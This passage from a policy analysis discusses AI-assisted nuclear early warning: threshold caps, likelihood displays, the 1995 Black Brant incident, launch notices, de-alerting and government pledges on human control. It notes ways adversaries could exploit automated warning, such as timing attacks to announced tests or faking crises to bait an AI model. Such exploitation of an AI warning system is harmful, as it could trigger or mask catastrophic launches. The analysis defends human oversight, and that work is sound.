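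A less ambitious tool that shows the results of a list of checks seems better. It would check whether the sensor site's own screen shows the missile, whether a satellite is passing through that part of the sky, whether the sun is at a bad angle, whether anyone is running test software, and whether a launch is due. Sankaran attributes Petrov's decision partly to a gut feeling, but the small number of missiles and the newness of the system were reasons that could have gone on such a list.

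An adversary could also exploit the list, for example by attacking when the sun is at a bad angle or during an announced test. An article for USI of India, a defence think tank, describes the more general risk that states confident of how an AI model will predict them may adopt deceptive stances to bait it. The best protection is to limit what the tool can do. In the staged scheme, an explanation could delay a visible dispersal or a launch, but it could not cancel a second look or send the extra staff home, so the crew would still be checking if the tool were wrong. Automation bias makes this limit more important, because people who trust a reassuring machine tend to stop looking.

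### Showing tension separately, and capping it

A warning display can give the sensor evidence and the prior as two separate figures. For example, it might show that the sensor readings are 500 times as probable in an attack as otherwise, and then show what follows from several priors:

| Prior chance of attack | Chance of attack after the sensor evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
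| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

The prior currently in force would appear beside these figures, with the name of the person who chose it and the date. A leader who has read the morning's intelligence could then see whether the figures already include it, which guards against counting the tension twice. Investigators could also tell afterwards whether the sensors or the political judgement went wrong.

The main objection to this layout is that people misread likelihood ratios. A tired officer may take "500 times as probable in an attack" to mean that the odds of attack are 500 to 1, which is wrong in every row of the table. A leader who is shown three answers may choose the one that matches their fears at the time. The sensor figure is accurate only if the noise estimate behind it is, and that estimate may be out of date in a crisis. The layout would need testing on crews under time pressure before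 anyone relied on it.

A cap would limit how far tension could move the result. Suppose the software could never multiply the peacetime odds of attack by more than 100. In the worked example's crisis, where the right multiplier is 1,000, the cutoff would fall to 4.54 instead of 4.15, and the detector would miss 7 per cent of attacks instead of 3. If the crisis is imaginary, the cap would cut false alarms to just over a sixth of what they would be without it, and 24 per cent of alarms would be real instead of 5.5.

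When F equals M, the cap is worth having if false crisis days outnumber true ones by more than about two to one. If one three-week crisis occurs every 50 years, that ratio amounts to about 40 false crisis days over the same period, which almost any program scanning the news would exceed. The cap also limits what a rival can gain by faking a crisis.

The cap does the most harm when the danger is greatest. If the true chance of attack on a given day were one in ten, the capped detector would miss 7 per cent of attacks, while an uncapped one would miss 0.4 per cent. The software should therefore be bound by the cap, but a commander should be able to exceed it by signing for the decision. The cap should not apply to second looks.

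### Launch notices and the 1995 rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole, in view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

Norway had given notice of the launch and of the areas where mariners should watch for impacts. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and it may not have reached the warning command centre either. The rocket was also much larger than anything previously launched from that site, so past experience may have misled the crew. Norway later updated its notification procedures. A missing notice had caused the alarm at Moorestown over a test missile in October 1962.

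A launch notice is powerful evidence if it reaches the crew. When a crew knows that one rocket will leave Andøya that morning and head north, its track is almost certain to appear whether or not an attack is coming, so it isn't evidence of one. Without the notice, the same track might seem hundreds of times more likely in an attack than otherwise. Notices should go straight to the warning centres, which should have to acknowledge them. Software is well suited to matching tracks to notices, because the crew can check the result at a glance.

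The incident also shows how a false alarm can distort the prior. That day the news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had intercepted the missile, although Russia had no such defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. During that hour, a program that estimated tension from the news would have treated the interception as real.

An attacker could announce a test and fire a weapon instead. The notice would account only for a missile that matched the announced time, place and direction, so any second missile would still be unexplained. But even one missile could do serious damage, for example by disabling communications ahead of a larger attack, so a match should lower the alarm, but tracking should continue.

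The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles, but the agreement did not cover other countries' research rockets. In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but the centre never opened.

Shared data would help most when an alarm is an honest mistake. Raw sensor data are more convincing than a denial to the extent that they are harder to fake at short notice. But either side could cut the connection in a crisis, when the data would matter most, and the other might take that as a sign of attack. A military may also refuse to share data because doing so would reveal what its sensors cannot detect.

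### Buying time

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War*, former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn propose taking American and Russian weapons off "prompt-launch" postures, in which they can launch and hit their targets within minutes. With more time, leaders could check an alarm thoroughly, and the exact alert threshold would matter less.

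Barrett and colleagues estimated what two such changes might achieve. In the first, which Podvig had suggested, each country keeps its forces at a lower level of alert half of the time, in secret, so that an attacker could never be sure when to strike. The second is the withdrawal of missile submarines described earlier. The table gives the study's median estimates of the yearly chance of inadvertent war, combining calm periods and crises.

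| | One country does it | Both do it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Lower alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Submarines kept far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Because one country can gain by acting alone, a government need not wait for an agreement. The estimate for lower alert is the weaker of the two because it assumes that a false alarm during a period of lower alert cannot lead to a launch. It also assumes that the alternation continues through a crisis, when commanders would most want to stop it. Returning every missile to full alert during a crisis would be one more visible step that the other side might respond to. Secrecy protects the forces from a well-timed attack, but it also prevents the other side from verifying that the risk has fallen.

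Submarines raise the opposite difficulty. The other country has to believe they are far away, but the more precisely it knows their location, the easier they are to attack.

### Reviews that test the thresholds

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It argued that older reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

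The need already exists. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" in analysing large streams of data.

Reviewers of alert thresholds could replay the data from past false alarms through the current software at its calm and crisis settings. They could disconnect a radar during an exercise and see whether the crew treated the loss as an attack. They could trace the reports behind a past estimate of tension and count how many came from the same source. Moniz and Nunn add a test for hacking, since hackers could insert a false warning of attack and blame it on an innocent country.

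Reviews also have limits. Podvig observes that secrecy and the separation between offices restrict what nuclear organisations can learn from past incidents, and reviewers would face the same restrictions. Software may also change several times between reviews, so a new model should trigger a fresh review. Because the record contains no missed attacks, each review would need to include simulated attacks, though these are imperfect, and report which ones the system missed.

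### What governments have promised

The promises so far are about who decides to use nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covers only that decision, the last stage of the scheme above.

US law is slightly broader. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether orders are genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. The act sets no standard for the evidence that reaches the president.

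France and Britain, like the United States in 2022, have promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes missile warning. But a person could be involved by approving software that lowers its own threshold whenever tension rises, or by passing on an alert without being able to check it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments.

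The fullest international text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 80/23), adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also expresses concern about shorter response times, and about biased or inaccurate AI outputs that could lead to accidental use. It does not mention early warning or how much evidence an alert should require.

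General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and no nuclear-weapon state voted for this one, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the draft, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of the opponents had already promised human control, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing the principle. A broader resolution on military AI won more support, passing its committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

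UN member states met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first on the topic under UN auspices. Resolution 80/23 put its subject on the agenda of the General Assembly's next session.

The statement that comes closest to the subject of warning is from countries without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could raise nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

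None of these texts specifies whether an alert threshold may change with political tension, who may change it, or for how long. A government could keep every promise in them even if its software lowered the threshold in each crisis.

Resolution 80/23 offers a starting point because it invites states to voluntarily tell international forums how they implement human control. A state could declare there that political intelligence will never replace a second sensor in a decision to launch. Other governments could not verify this, and an attacker would learn from the declaration which sensors to blind. A state whose forces would survive an attack could accept that risk.
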